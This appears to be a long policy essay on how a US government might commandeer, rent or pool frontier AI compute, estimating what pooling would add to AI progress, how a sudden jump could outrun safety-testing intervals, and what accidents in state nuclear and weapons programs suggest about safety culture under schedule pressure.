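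These sums are probably too low for a takeover at the end of 2026. OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025. The sums also leave out lost sales. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). A developer repaid only for its compute might therefore lose revenue worth almost twice as much.

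### Electricity

Existing data centers are tempting targets because they already have power. New ones can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in some places, according to Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*. Developers that have secured power can build much faster. The sites that Epoch AI tracks take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt.

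In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which was more computing power than OpenAI's whole fleet had nine months earlier. A government could claim a shipment of that size without switching off anyone's servers, but it would then need a site to run the chips, probably with more than a gigawatt of power.

Priority orders could shorten a government site's wait for equipment such as large transformers, which can take years to arrive. This might delay deliveries to a utility replacing old equipment. The government can't use these orders to approve a transmission line or settle a dispute over its route.

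Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act separately allows the energy secretary to order temporary grid connections and require power plants to run during a war or an electricity shortage. In 2025 the Energy Department used this authority to keep a Michigan coal plant open past its planned closing date. A president could probably use it to keep electricity flowing to a commandeered cluster. It adds little supply, though, so households or factories might have to use less on the hottest days.

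Local opposition slows construction too. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a plan to annex land for a large data center after residents protested its water and electricity use. In Memphis, SpaceX's AI company avoided part of the wait for grid power by installing gas turbines at Colossus, and residents then fought the turbines over air pollution. The DPA does not override zoning or pollution rules. A government that seized a finished site would avoid most of these disputes but would take over any still under way.

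### What governments already do

The US government already gets compute in several ways without a takeover, and the simplest is to buy it. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing capacity for federal agencies, adding nearly 1.3 gigawatts. That is more than the servers at New Carlisle could draw a year later.

The federal government also offers land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private companies to build AI data centers and power plants. Local zoning boards generally have no authority over federal property. As the landlord, the government could also ask, before anyone builds, for a lease that includes security rules or a right to use the compute in an emergency. Lenders would then know about that right when they set their interest rates.

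The government's own machines are small by comparison. El Capitan, the main supercomputer at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, has about 44,500 AMD chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic AI uses. Together they provide less than 3 percent of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Argonne National Laboratory is building a much larger system, Solstice, with Nvidia and Oracle. Its announced 100,000 newer Nvidia chips would equal about a seventh of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

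These machines are part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump started in November 2025. The Energy Department is supposed to combine the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories into one AI platform for research. The executive order calls the effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", but it does not merge AI companies or take their data centers. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

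The Hamiltonian Journal essay argues that Genesis is not enough, because it is a laboratory program that cannot coordinate large-scale private construction. The essay proposes adding a national consortium with a mostly private board, which would arrange power and shared computing but not build AGI itself. The model is SEMATECH, a group of fourteen American chip companies that shared research costs with the Pentagon from 1987 and gave up federal money in the mid-1990s. SEMATECH shows that competitors can cooperate on manufacturing research, but it is weaker evidence that they would give up compute they need for their own products.

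### The most workable form

Renting capacity from the companies that run it looks like the most workable form of control, with priority orders as a backup if they refuse. The best evidence is a private deal from the spring of 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent part of Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, a cluster of about 300,000 H100-equivalents that a competitor had built for its own models. The price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can cancel, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Evidently, a very large cluster can be turned over to a new user without being sold. But Anthropic wanted the machines, already knew how to use Nvidia chips and paid a price the owner liked. An unwilling owner could be slow to share what it knows about the system.

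The railroads of 1918 and the contractor-operated plants of the Second World War also support leaving the operators in place. For a longer program, leases on federal land that include an emergency clause seem better than repeated orders to cloud companies, although nobody has tested such a clause. Seizure ranks last because, although the government could get the same chips, it would put the loans at risk and give the engineers a reason to leave.

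Renting gives the government compute but no model or research team. To train its own frontier model, the government would still have to recruit researchers or bring in a developer. It would also make its own decisions about safety. A cloud company can see how much electricity a customer's training run uses, but it usually can't tell what the model is learning or whether anyone has tested it.

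## Estimates of how much pooled compute would speed up AI

A government that controlled several companies' clusters could train a much larger model than any one of those companies could. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (July 2025), Berg and Ho of Epoch AI estimated that a US national project could finish a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That would use about 500 times as much compute as xAI's Grok 3, the largest run known at the time, and about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. They assumed the project would have plenty of money and political support, and asked what chips and electricity would allow. They did not predict or recommend such a project.

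### The calculation behind 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Berg and Ho made two estimates. One starts from a budget. At its peak the Apollo program took about 0.8 percent of US GDP, which would be $244 billion a year today, twice the equivalent figure for the Manhattan Project. The calculation then goes like this:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years. About 80 percent of that, or $195 billion a year, buys hardware.
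2. An Nvidia H100 performs about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar it costs, so the first year's money buys 4.3 × 10²¹ operations per second.
3. Chips improve by 30 percent a year for the same price. The second year's money buys 5.6 × 10²¹ and the third year's 7.3 × 10²¹, for a total of 1.7 × 10²².
4. Engineers can double the speed by using less precise numbers, but the chips do useful work at only 40 percent of their top speed. That leaves 1.4 × 10²² operations per second.
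5. A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so the project can perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

The other estimate starts from chip sales. Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's revenue, multiplied it by the US share of the world's AI compute, and concluded that the US would have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. They estimated that a 100-day run on all of them would take about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But at the speed and utilization used in the budget estimate, 27 million H100s would perform only about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in that time, which is close to the headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹.

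The electricity estimate is the weaker half of the analysis. Berg and Ho calculate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average demand of 5.7 gigawatts. They think the government could find that much in one place, for example by claiming most of the 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired plants due to open in 2027. But at Epoch AI's later figure of about 945 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the same chips would need almost 29 gigawatts. Even if newer, more efficient chips halved that total, it would still be about twice Berg and Ho's figure. One reason for the gap may be that they list the 40 percent utilization among their power assumptions, although a chip waiting for data still draws a lot of power.

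They also suggest requisitioning electricity from nearby power plants under the DPA, but the act no longer authorizes requisitions. A project would need close to 29 gigawatts in one place only if it moved all the chips there, and most of them already have power where they are.

Berg and Ho list several other reasons for doubt. If the project took place during a war, for example over Taiwan, Nvidia might be unable to supply all the chips. A huge purchase would also drive up prices, so each dollar would buy less than in step 2. And developers don't normally jump to a run hundreds of times larger than their last. They do trial runs first to find out what breaks, and extra money can't make up for the time these take. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed far more human effort than expected, perhaps partly for this reason.

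### What pooling adds by itself

Berg and Ho describe the whole national project as an acceleration of about two years. A rough check gives about 1.7 years. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. Starting from Grok 3's 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025, that trend would reach about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by the end of 2027. The project could use ten times that much, a level the trend would take about another 1.7 years to reach.

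Pooling accounts for well over half of this. In a footnote, Berg and Ho estimate that consolidating the country's compute, with no extra money or power, would give the largest project four to five times as much as before. To turn a multiple into time, one asks how many years of normal growth would produce it. If compute grows fourfold a year and pooling multiplies it by five, then 4 to the power *t* equals 5, so:

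*t* = log 5 / log 4 = 0.699 / 0.602 = 1.16 years, or about 14 months.

Doubling the compute saves six months, and quadrupling it saves one year. The time saved grows with the logarithm of compute, so adding each additional company's compute saves less time than adding the previous company's.

Estimates of chip use at the end of 2025 put OpenAI first, with about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and the five largest American developers together at about 6.1 million.

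| What the state pools | Multiple of OpenAI's compute | Time saved if compute grows 4x a year | Time saved if it grows 3x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, which all use Nvidia chips | 1.9 | 6 months | 7 months |
| All five developers | 3.6 | 11 months | 14 months |
| Berg and Ho's estimate | 4–5 | 12–14 months | 15–18 months |
| Every AI chip in the United States | 6.8 | 17 months | 21 months |

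The scenario in the last row would shut down every commercial AI service in the country. The one in the top row may be closest to what a state could do in its first months, given how long it takes to move a training program from one company's chips to another's. All of these gains are one-time, because once the state has pooled the chips, the total grows only as fast as factories can deliver new ones.

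### Why more money would add little

Private companies' combined spending plans have since passed Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized budget. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The total of $720–740 billion is about three times Berg and Ho's budget.

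Only part of this money buys AI chips. About a third of the cost of an AI data center goes to the building, power equipment and other things besides computing hardware. Amazon's figure also includes warehouses, and all four companies build some of their data centers abroad. But even if only half of the money went to AI hardware, the companies would spend up to $370 billion on it in one year, compared with $195 billion in Berg and Ho's calculation.

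The chips also seem to have arrived early. The United States had roughly 11.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that number tripled again in 2026, the country passed Berg and Ho's 27 million around October, more than a year ahead of their schedule. The five developers would then have about 18 million together at the end of 2026. A 100-day run on all of those chips would use about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, or about 6 × 10²⁸ if half of them kept serving customers.

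If the government added $244 billion a year to the companies' $740 billion, total spending would rise by a third. At fourfold annual growth, that would save about two and a half months, but only if prices stayed the same. They probably wouldn't, since memory makers have already sold everything they can produce. In October, Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the company evidently had more money than it could spend. In 2026, a state could instead add the power to put competitors' chips to work on one model.

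### From compute to capability

A larger run does not produce a proportionally better model. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text. Researchers score it by its loss, which measures how much the correct continuation surprises it on average, so lower is better. A scaling law relates the loss to compute. In its simplest form:

loss = *E* + *k* / *C*ᵃ

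Here *C* is the compute, *E* is the loss from the part of the text that no model could predict, and *k* and *a* are numbers that researchers fit to past runs. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla formula implies that *a* is about 0.15. Since 5 to the power 0.15 is about 1.27, a fivefold increase in compute removes about 21 percent of the avoidable loss, the part above *E*. Another fivefold increase removes about 21 percent of what is left.

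This can now be expressed using OpenAI's own loss figures, which its chief scientist published in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). On a test set taken from OpenAI's code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that models gave to the correct next piece of code rose from 37 to 47 percent between GPT-3.5 and the mathematics model. Much of what AI learned to do in those years therefore corresponds to a fairly small change in this probability.

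A fivefold increase in compute would lower OpenAI's score by about 0.026 or 0.056, according to two rough estimates. The first is based on the score's recent rate of decline. Cotra and Denain (2026), who work at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. At that pace, it would fall by about 0.026 over the 14 months saved by pooling. The second estimate is based on the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which lowered the score by 0.08. If GPT-4 used ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, an illustrative figure, a fivefold increase would lower the score by about 0.056.

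Pooling would then take a model from 0.76 to somewhere between 0.73 and 0.70. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. A pooled run might therefore come close to that range or cover less than half the distance, and there is too little data to tell which. It could also get below 0.70, because, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, some improvements in training methods help very little in small runs and a great deal in large ones.

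Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general capability index. The leading model on Epoch AI's index scored about 145 in March 2025 and 159 a year later. Reinforcement learning and related methods thus produced a larger gain than a year of progress at the frontier, with almost no change in loss.

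The year Berg and Ho estimate is therefore a year of growth in compute, which is less than a year of progress in AI because developers also find better methods. If those methods made training three times as efficient each year while compute grew fourfold, a normal year would bring a twelvefold combined gain. A fivefold increase in compute from pooling would then equal about eight months of progress, or roughly 9 points on Epoch AI's index.

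### A baseline that is moving faster

All of these conversions use the pace of progress before 2026. Cotra and Denain find that since February 2026 OpenAI's score has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. If that pace lasts, OpenAI would make the same gain on its own in two to four months as it would from pooling, which is a small lead for the effort of commandeering the country's compute.

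Whether the pace will last depends on its cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and mentions a worry that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous commenter, offers an ordinary explanation for the pace. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of new chips at once. If gw is right, the curve will flatten when that backlog is gone. The steep part would also be the nearest thing to an observed example of a jump from pooling compute, since in both cases a developer suddenly trains with far more compute than its last model used.

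Other measures show a smaller change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of what models can do show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. To explain this difference, METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers.

There is better evidence that AI has started to speed up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI. Growth in training compute did not explain the speedup. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to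 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests more simply that OpenAI and Anthropic got the same benefit from the same method at different times. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If this explanation is right, AI assistance would account for less of the speedup.

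Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, credits AI with less than half of the speedup, because Anthropic would also have given its more productive researchers more chips for experiments. The argument uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)⁰·⁵⁵ × (compute for experiments)⁰·⁴⁵.

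This formula suggests that a state could instead use pooled compute for research experiments. If it gave one company's researchers five times as many chips for experiments, their progress would speed up by a factor of 5^0.45, or about 2.1. That is as large as the whole acceleration METR found at Anthropic, and it would last as long as the researchers kept the chips. Over a year, it would add about 13 months of software progress, whereas one giant training run would bring a single jump. The state would have to choose how to divide the chips between experiments and training, since the same chips can't do both at once.

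The exponents are guesses, and the value of extra experiments depends on whether a lack of compute is holding researchers back. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a twofold speedup from labor has already ruled out the strongest claims about a compute bottleneck, but that a bottleneck could still appear later. METR reportedly found no bottleneck ahead, though Anthropic redacted the analysis (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If a bottleneck does appear, chips from other companies will be more useful to a state project than they are now.

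### Merged secrets

A single project would also combine what the companies know. Anthropic evidently believes its knowledge would help competitors. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki also hesitated to publish OpenAI's loss figures because they show competitors where the company stands.

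The gain from a merger depends on how many secret methods the companies already have in common without knowing it. Suppose each of five developers has ten methods that each make training 10 percent more efficient, and that the gains multiply.

- If all five know the same nine methods and each has one of its own, the merged project has 14. Its training becomes about 1.5 times as efficient as any one company's was.
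- If they share only five and each has five of its own, the merged project has 30 methods. Its training becomes 6.7 times as efficient, a larger gain than the fivefold increase from pooling chips.

The true overlap between companies' methods is unknown. Engineers often move between companies, and on nostalgebraist's reading, Anthropic's late-2025 speedup came from a method that OpenAI had about a year earlier. Both suggest a large overlap and a small gain from sharing. Methods may also fail to combine, because a trick that works with one company's model design can be useless in another's. But unlike chips, methods can be used by every team at the same time, so a government could get this gain by making companies exchange methods, without redirecting any compute. Companies would have much less reason to look for new methods, though, if they expected to hand them over.

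### What lost competition would cost

A merger would also remove the competitive pressure and variety that come with having several developers. No one has measured how much that would slow American AI. If gw is right, OpenAI was stuck on pretraining for two years, but customers could turn to Anthropic and Google in the meantime, and OpenAI had competitors to catch up with. If a single national project had got stuck in the same way, it would have held back the whole country, and perhaps nobody would have known that faster progress was possible.

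A project can deliberately preserve some variety in its research. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends a separate team for each line of safety research because nobody knows which will succeed. Managers could do the same for capabilities research, but they would have to keep funding methods that looked worse than the favorite. If the project was founded to save time, they would be strongly tempted to cut those methods.

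A slowdown matters less in a short race than in a long one. If pooling puts the project 12 months ahead of where the leading company would have been, and progress then runs 20 percent slower, the project loses 0.2 months of that lead each month and has none left after five years. In a two-year race, progress would have to fall by half to cancel the gain. If only the Nvidia clusters can work together, the project gains just six months. If the reorganization also stops work for three months, a 20 percent slowdown erases the remaining three-month lead in 15 months. A takeover that drove away many of the best researchers could erase the lead even sooner.

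### How a jump can outrun safety tests

Some developers have used growth in effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with improvements in training methods, to decide when to test models for dangerous abilities. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, as of September 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Companies often rewrite these frameworks, and a state project might not adopt any of them, so the figures are best read as examples of what developers have considered a safe interval between tests.

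The table shows how many of these intervals a pooled project could cross with its first large run. The lower rows also include the gains from merging secrets in the two examples above.

| Gain in effective compute | Test every 2x | Test every 4x | Test every 6x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x, from pooled chips alone | 2.3 intervals | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 7.3x, with a few new methods | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 34x, with many new methods | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

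The project could still pause the run to test the unfinished model, but it would have much less time for testing. If the compute used for a company's largest model grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months. A pooled run that uses five times the compute of the previous record over 100 days would pass that record on day 20, double it on day 40 and reach four times the record on day 80. Testers would have 20 days for the first doubling and 40 days for the second, instead of six months for each.

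Tests of an unfinished model can also miss abilities that appear later, since reinforcement learning mostly comes after pretraining. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 shows how much that stage can add. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. He was responding to Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A state project could adopt such limits without a competitor's consent. But even with a good forecast of loss, its staff would not know what the model will be able to do. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted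 which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve.

Thresholds are hard to apply even without a sudden jump. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out 16 weeks after the date it assessed, which is longer than the pooled run in the example.

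If the project stopped for three weeks of testing at twice the old record and three more at four times, it would use only about a tenth of the 14 months that pooling had saved. Leaving the five developers' 6.1 million H100-equivalents idle for those six weeks would cost about $12 billion at $2 an hour each, or less if safety researchers used the chips during the pauses.

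## Accidents and safety practice in state weapons and reactor programs

A state that took over frontier AI development might keep the companies' engineers, but the state would decide when safety concerns justify a delay. Governments have run other dangerous technical programs under military pressure since 1942. People died in some of them because of carelessness that the programs' own staff recognized at the time, while other programs went decades without a serious accident.

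### Safety culture after Chernobyl

In April 1986, a Soviet state reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a test of whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. A grid controller in Kyiv had delayed the test about ten hours because the grid needed electricity, so it fell to a night shift that had not prepared for it. The operators ran the reactor at very low power, where its design made it unstable. According to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, nobody had told the operating organization how hazardous this was.

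The term "safety culture" comes from an expert group's review of the accident for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that year. The group's later report, *Safety Culture* (1991), defines it as the characteristics and attitudes that make safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance". In practice, this means enough experienced staff to work without haste, an internal safety unit that reports directly to senior managers, and a policy that puts safety first, "overriding if necessary the demands of production or project schedules". The group expected every organization to reply that it already did this. Because nobody can observe attitudes directly, the group advised looking for visible signs of them. In historical cases, the most useful signs are what the staff knew, who could object, and what happened when a precaution threatened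 the schedule.

### Two deaths at Los Alamos

Physicists at Los Alamos, the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory, needed to know how close a plutonium core was to a runaway chain reaction. They surrounded the core step by step with material that reflects neutrons back into the metal, and watched the neutron count rise. On August 21, 1945, Harry Daghlian was stacking blocks around a core by hand at night, with no other scientist present. His instruments showed that one more block would set off a runaway reaction. He dropped the block onto the core as he pulled it away, and died 25 days later.

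Nine months after Daghlian's accident, Louis Slotin showed colleagues a similar experiment with the same core. He held up the top half of a beryllium shell with a screwdriver instead of using spacers, and the screwdriver slipped. A witness saw a blue light and felt intense heat before Slotin knocked the halves apart with his hands, according to the Los Alamos Historical Society's *The Slotin Accident*. Slotin died nine days later. The US Atomic Energy Commission's *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (1971) lists the cause of both accidents as "Hand stacking reflector".

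Both men understood the danger. They had worked on an earlier series of experiments in which an unexpectedly large burst exposed staff to radiation, according to slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The physicist Enrico Fermi reportedly warned Slotin that he would be dead within a year if he kept doing the experiment, but this was only advice, and Slotin was free to ignore it.

Wartime urgency explains why the laboratory started doing these experiments by hand, but not why Slotin was still doing so in May 1946, when the war was over and no other country had a bomb. Aschenbrenner expects a project with a long lead to use some of it for safety. Los Alamos had a lead of more than three years at the time, but it switched to remote control only after Slotin, too, had died.

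### The plutonium plants

The Hanford plant in Washington State dissolved irradiated uranium fuel to extract plutonium, which sent radioactive iodine up the chimneys. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so the simplest precaution is to wait before dissolving the fuel. After 90 days, the fuel contains about 1/2,400 of its original iodine-131, compared with about 1/13 after 30 days. In 1945 the Army wanted plutonium quickly, and the plant sometimes waited only about a month. From 1944 through 1947 it released nearly 700,000 curies of iodine-131. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a commercial power plant in Pennsylvania, released roughly 15 to 20 curies. Hanford's radiation specialists pressed for longer waits, which managers adopted after the war.

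In December 1949 Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine. The Soviet Union had just tested its first bomb, and the US Air Force wanted to practice detecting plutonium plants from the air. Workers processed fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and did not use the equipment that normally removed iodine from the exhaust. People downwind did not learn about the experiment until 1986, so they could not object or stop drinking local milk at the time.

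Britain made plutonium in two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of northwest England. Neutrons gradually stored energy in the reactors' graphite blocks, and operators had to heat the graphite periodically to release that energy safely. In October 1957 they thought one release was stopping too early and heated the reactor again. Engineers had positioned the temperature sensors for normal operation, so the sensors missed the hottest spots, and the reactor caught fire. The operators had no detailed manual for the procedure, and the technical staff was small and overworked. The government wanted material for a hydrogen bomb before an international agreement could end testing.

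Despite the rush to build Windscale, the physicist John Cockcroft insisted on adding filters to its chimneys when construction was already under way. Others mocked them as "Cockcroft's Folly", but the filters caught much of the radioactive dust from the fire. Officials still had to ban milk from about 200 square miles of farmland. In 1959 Parliament responded with a law that set up independent licensing and inspection for nuclear sites but exempted the state's own Atomic Energy Authority, which had run Windscale.

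The explosion at Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant in the Urals, came less than two weeks before the Windscale fire. Mayak stored liquid waste in underground tanks that needed constant cooling because radioactive decay heated them. One tank's cooling system failed, and nobody repaired it in time. Faulty instruments hid the rising temperature. The waste dried into an explosive mixture of salts, and on September 29, 1957, it blew up with the force of at least 70 tons of TNT. Fallout covered a strip nearly 200 miles long, and the authorities moved about 10,000 people, most of them only after months.

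Mayak's managers knew the waste was dangerous. In its first years the plant had dumped highly radioactive waste into the Techa River, where villagers got their drinking water, because building proper storage would have delayed the first Soviet bomb. Managers could be punished for missing a plutonium target, and the villagers had no court or newspaper they could complain to.

### Two physics calculations

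An accident can also happen when everyone follows the plan but the science is wrong. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll. Physicists expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. About 40 percent of the lithium in its fuel was lithium-6, which turns into tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The physicists assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing. But fast neutrons also split the lithium-7, which produced much more tritium than the physicists had allowed for.

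The test commanders made a separate mistake by going ahead after forecasters reported, in the hours before the test, that winds at some heights were turning toward inhabited islands. Fallout burned people on Rongelap, whom the Navy evacuated about two days later, and sickened all 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Anyone with the power to stop the test could have waited for better wind, though none of them could have known about the lithium. The Soviet Union was close behind, having tested a bomb with similar fuel seven months earlier.

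A much more frightening prediction turned out well. In the summer of 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could set off a fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn the whole atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon concluded that this was practically impossible. Teller and two other physicists later worked through the problem in more detail:

1. Fusion would spread through the air only if the reacting nitrogen released energy faster than the hot gas lost it.
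2. Hot gas loses energy mainly by radiating it away, and physicists could calculate that loss well.
3. They could not yet measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed an extravagantly high rate.
4. Even then, the losses were always larger than the gains. At the worst temperature they considered, which no planned bomb could reach, the ratio was about 1.6.

The Bravo designers used their best estimate of how lithium-7 would behave, and it was wrong. The calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere used a deliberately pessimistic assumption, so the physicists could have been badly wrong about nitrogen and still reached the right answer. They also raised the problem three years before the first test, when nobody had a strong reason to want a particular result.

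The safety margin of 1.6 is smaller than most people would accept for the survival of the human race, and the report called for more research. The report is dated August 1946, a year after the first test, so it is hard to know exactly how much the physicists had shown before the test. No one outside the project checked their work.

### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet germ weapons program, wrote in his memoirs that a worker had removed a clogged exhaust filter and left a note, but his supervisor did not record the removal in the logbook. The next shift started the drying machines without a filter and ran them for hours. Alibek was not there and heard the story from colleagues, so the details are uncertain.

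If the story is right, the accident could happen without anyone deciding that production mattered more than safety. The plant worked in shifts around the clock, and the machine could run without its filter, so safety depended on every shift remembering to replace it. The program also violated a treaty the Soviet Union had signed in 1972, so the government could not let outside inspectors in. Local doctors had to treat the victims without knowing what had made them sick.

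### Rickover's reactors

The US Navy says it has operated reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the program from the late 1940s until 1982. His first submarine, *Nautilus*, was a Cold War prestige project, so he was working to a deadline and competing with a rival.

In September 1954, a small steam pipe burst on *Nautilus* while it was at the dock. Investigators found that the shipyard had installed the wrong type of pipe and could not tell from its records where else it had done so. Rickover ordered workers to replace all the suspect pipe, though this delayed the first voyage.

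Rickover could give such orders because of how the program was organized. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that promoted and regulated nuclear technology, so an admiral who wanted a ship sooner could not easily overrule him. His representatives in the shipyards reported directly to him. His office was responsible for a reactor from its first design to its disposal. He also interviewed officers before they could join the program. Teams of examiners later tested ships' crews, and a crew that failed could lose permission to run its reactor. Rickover's successors serve eight years, longer than most senior officers stay in one job.

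Rickover both built the reactors and judged whether they were safe, so he was not independent of production, but he was independent of the shipyards and fleet commanders, who had more to gain from early delivery. He also expected that one bad accident could turn the public and Congress against nuclear ships, so his own ambitions gave him a reason to be careful. The same arrangement under a less demanding director might have produced a different safety record.

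The Soviet navy is a useful comparison because it was also state-run and built the same kind of ship in the same years for the same rivalry. It rushed its submarine K-19 into service without a backup cooling system for the reactors. In 1961, one of the reactors lost its coolant at sea. Sailors built an emergency cooling system in the reactor compartment, and eight of them died of radiation sickness within weeks. In 1985, a reactor on another submarine exploded during refueling and killed ten people.

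### SUBSAFE after the loss of Thresher

Rickover's standards applied to the reactor but not to the rest of the ship. On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive off New England with 129 people aboard. The Navy's investigators thought a pipe carrying seawater had probably failed at a joint. The flooding then shut down the reactor, and ice blocked the air lines that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

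The Navy had evidence that the joints were poor. Before the dive, the shipyard had tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed joints with ultrasound, and about 14 percent fell below the standard. If the others were no better, *Thresher* went to sea with about 400 bad joints. More testing would have kept the ship in the yard longer, so the shipyard stopped.

Within months, the Navy created a program called SUBSAFE, which covers everything that keeps the sea out and everything a submarine needs to surface after a flood. It works roughly like this:

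1. Engineers list every pipe, valve and weld to which the rules apply.
2. For each one, workers must produce what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as a test result that someone else can check. An experienced welder's word does not count.
3. If a part falls short, the program manager, who answers for cost and schedule, cannot accept it on his own authority.
4. A separate technical authority decides which solutions are safe enough, and the manager can choose only among those.
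5. Another group audits the shipyard and the finished submarine. Without its certification, the submarine may not dive to its full depth.

In the *Thresher* case, step 3 would have stopped the dive, or at least required written approval from someone with no deadline to meet. Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 without SUBSAFE certification. Submarines also improved in other ways over those years, but the drop in losses is large. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators cited SUBSAFE and Rickover's program as models for NASA, another state agency that had allowed schedules to weaken its safety checks.

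### How AI companies behave today

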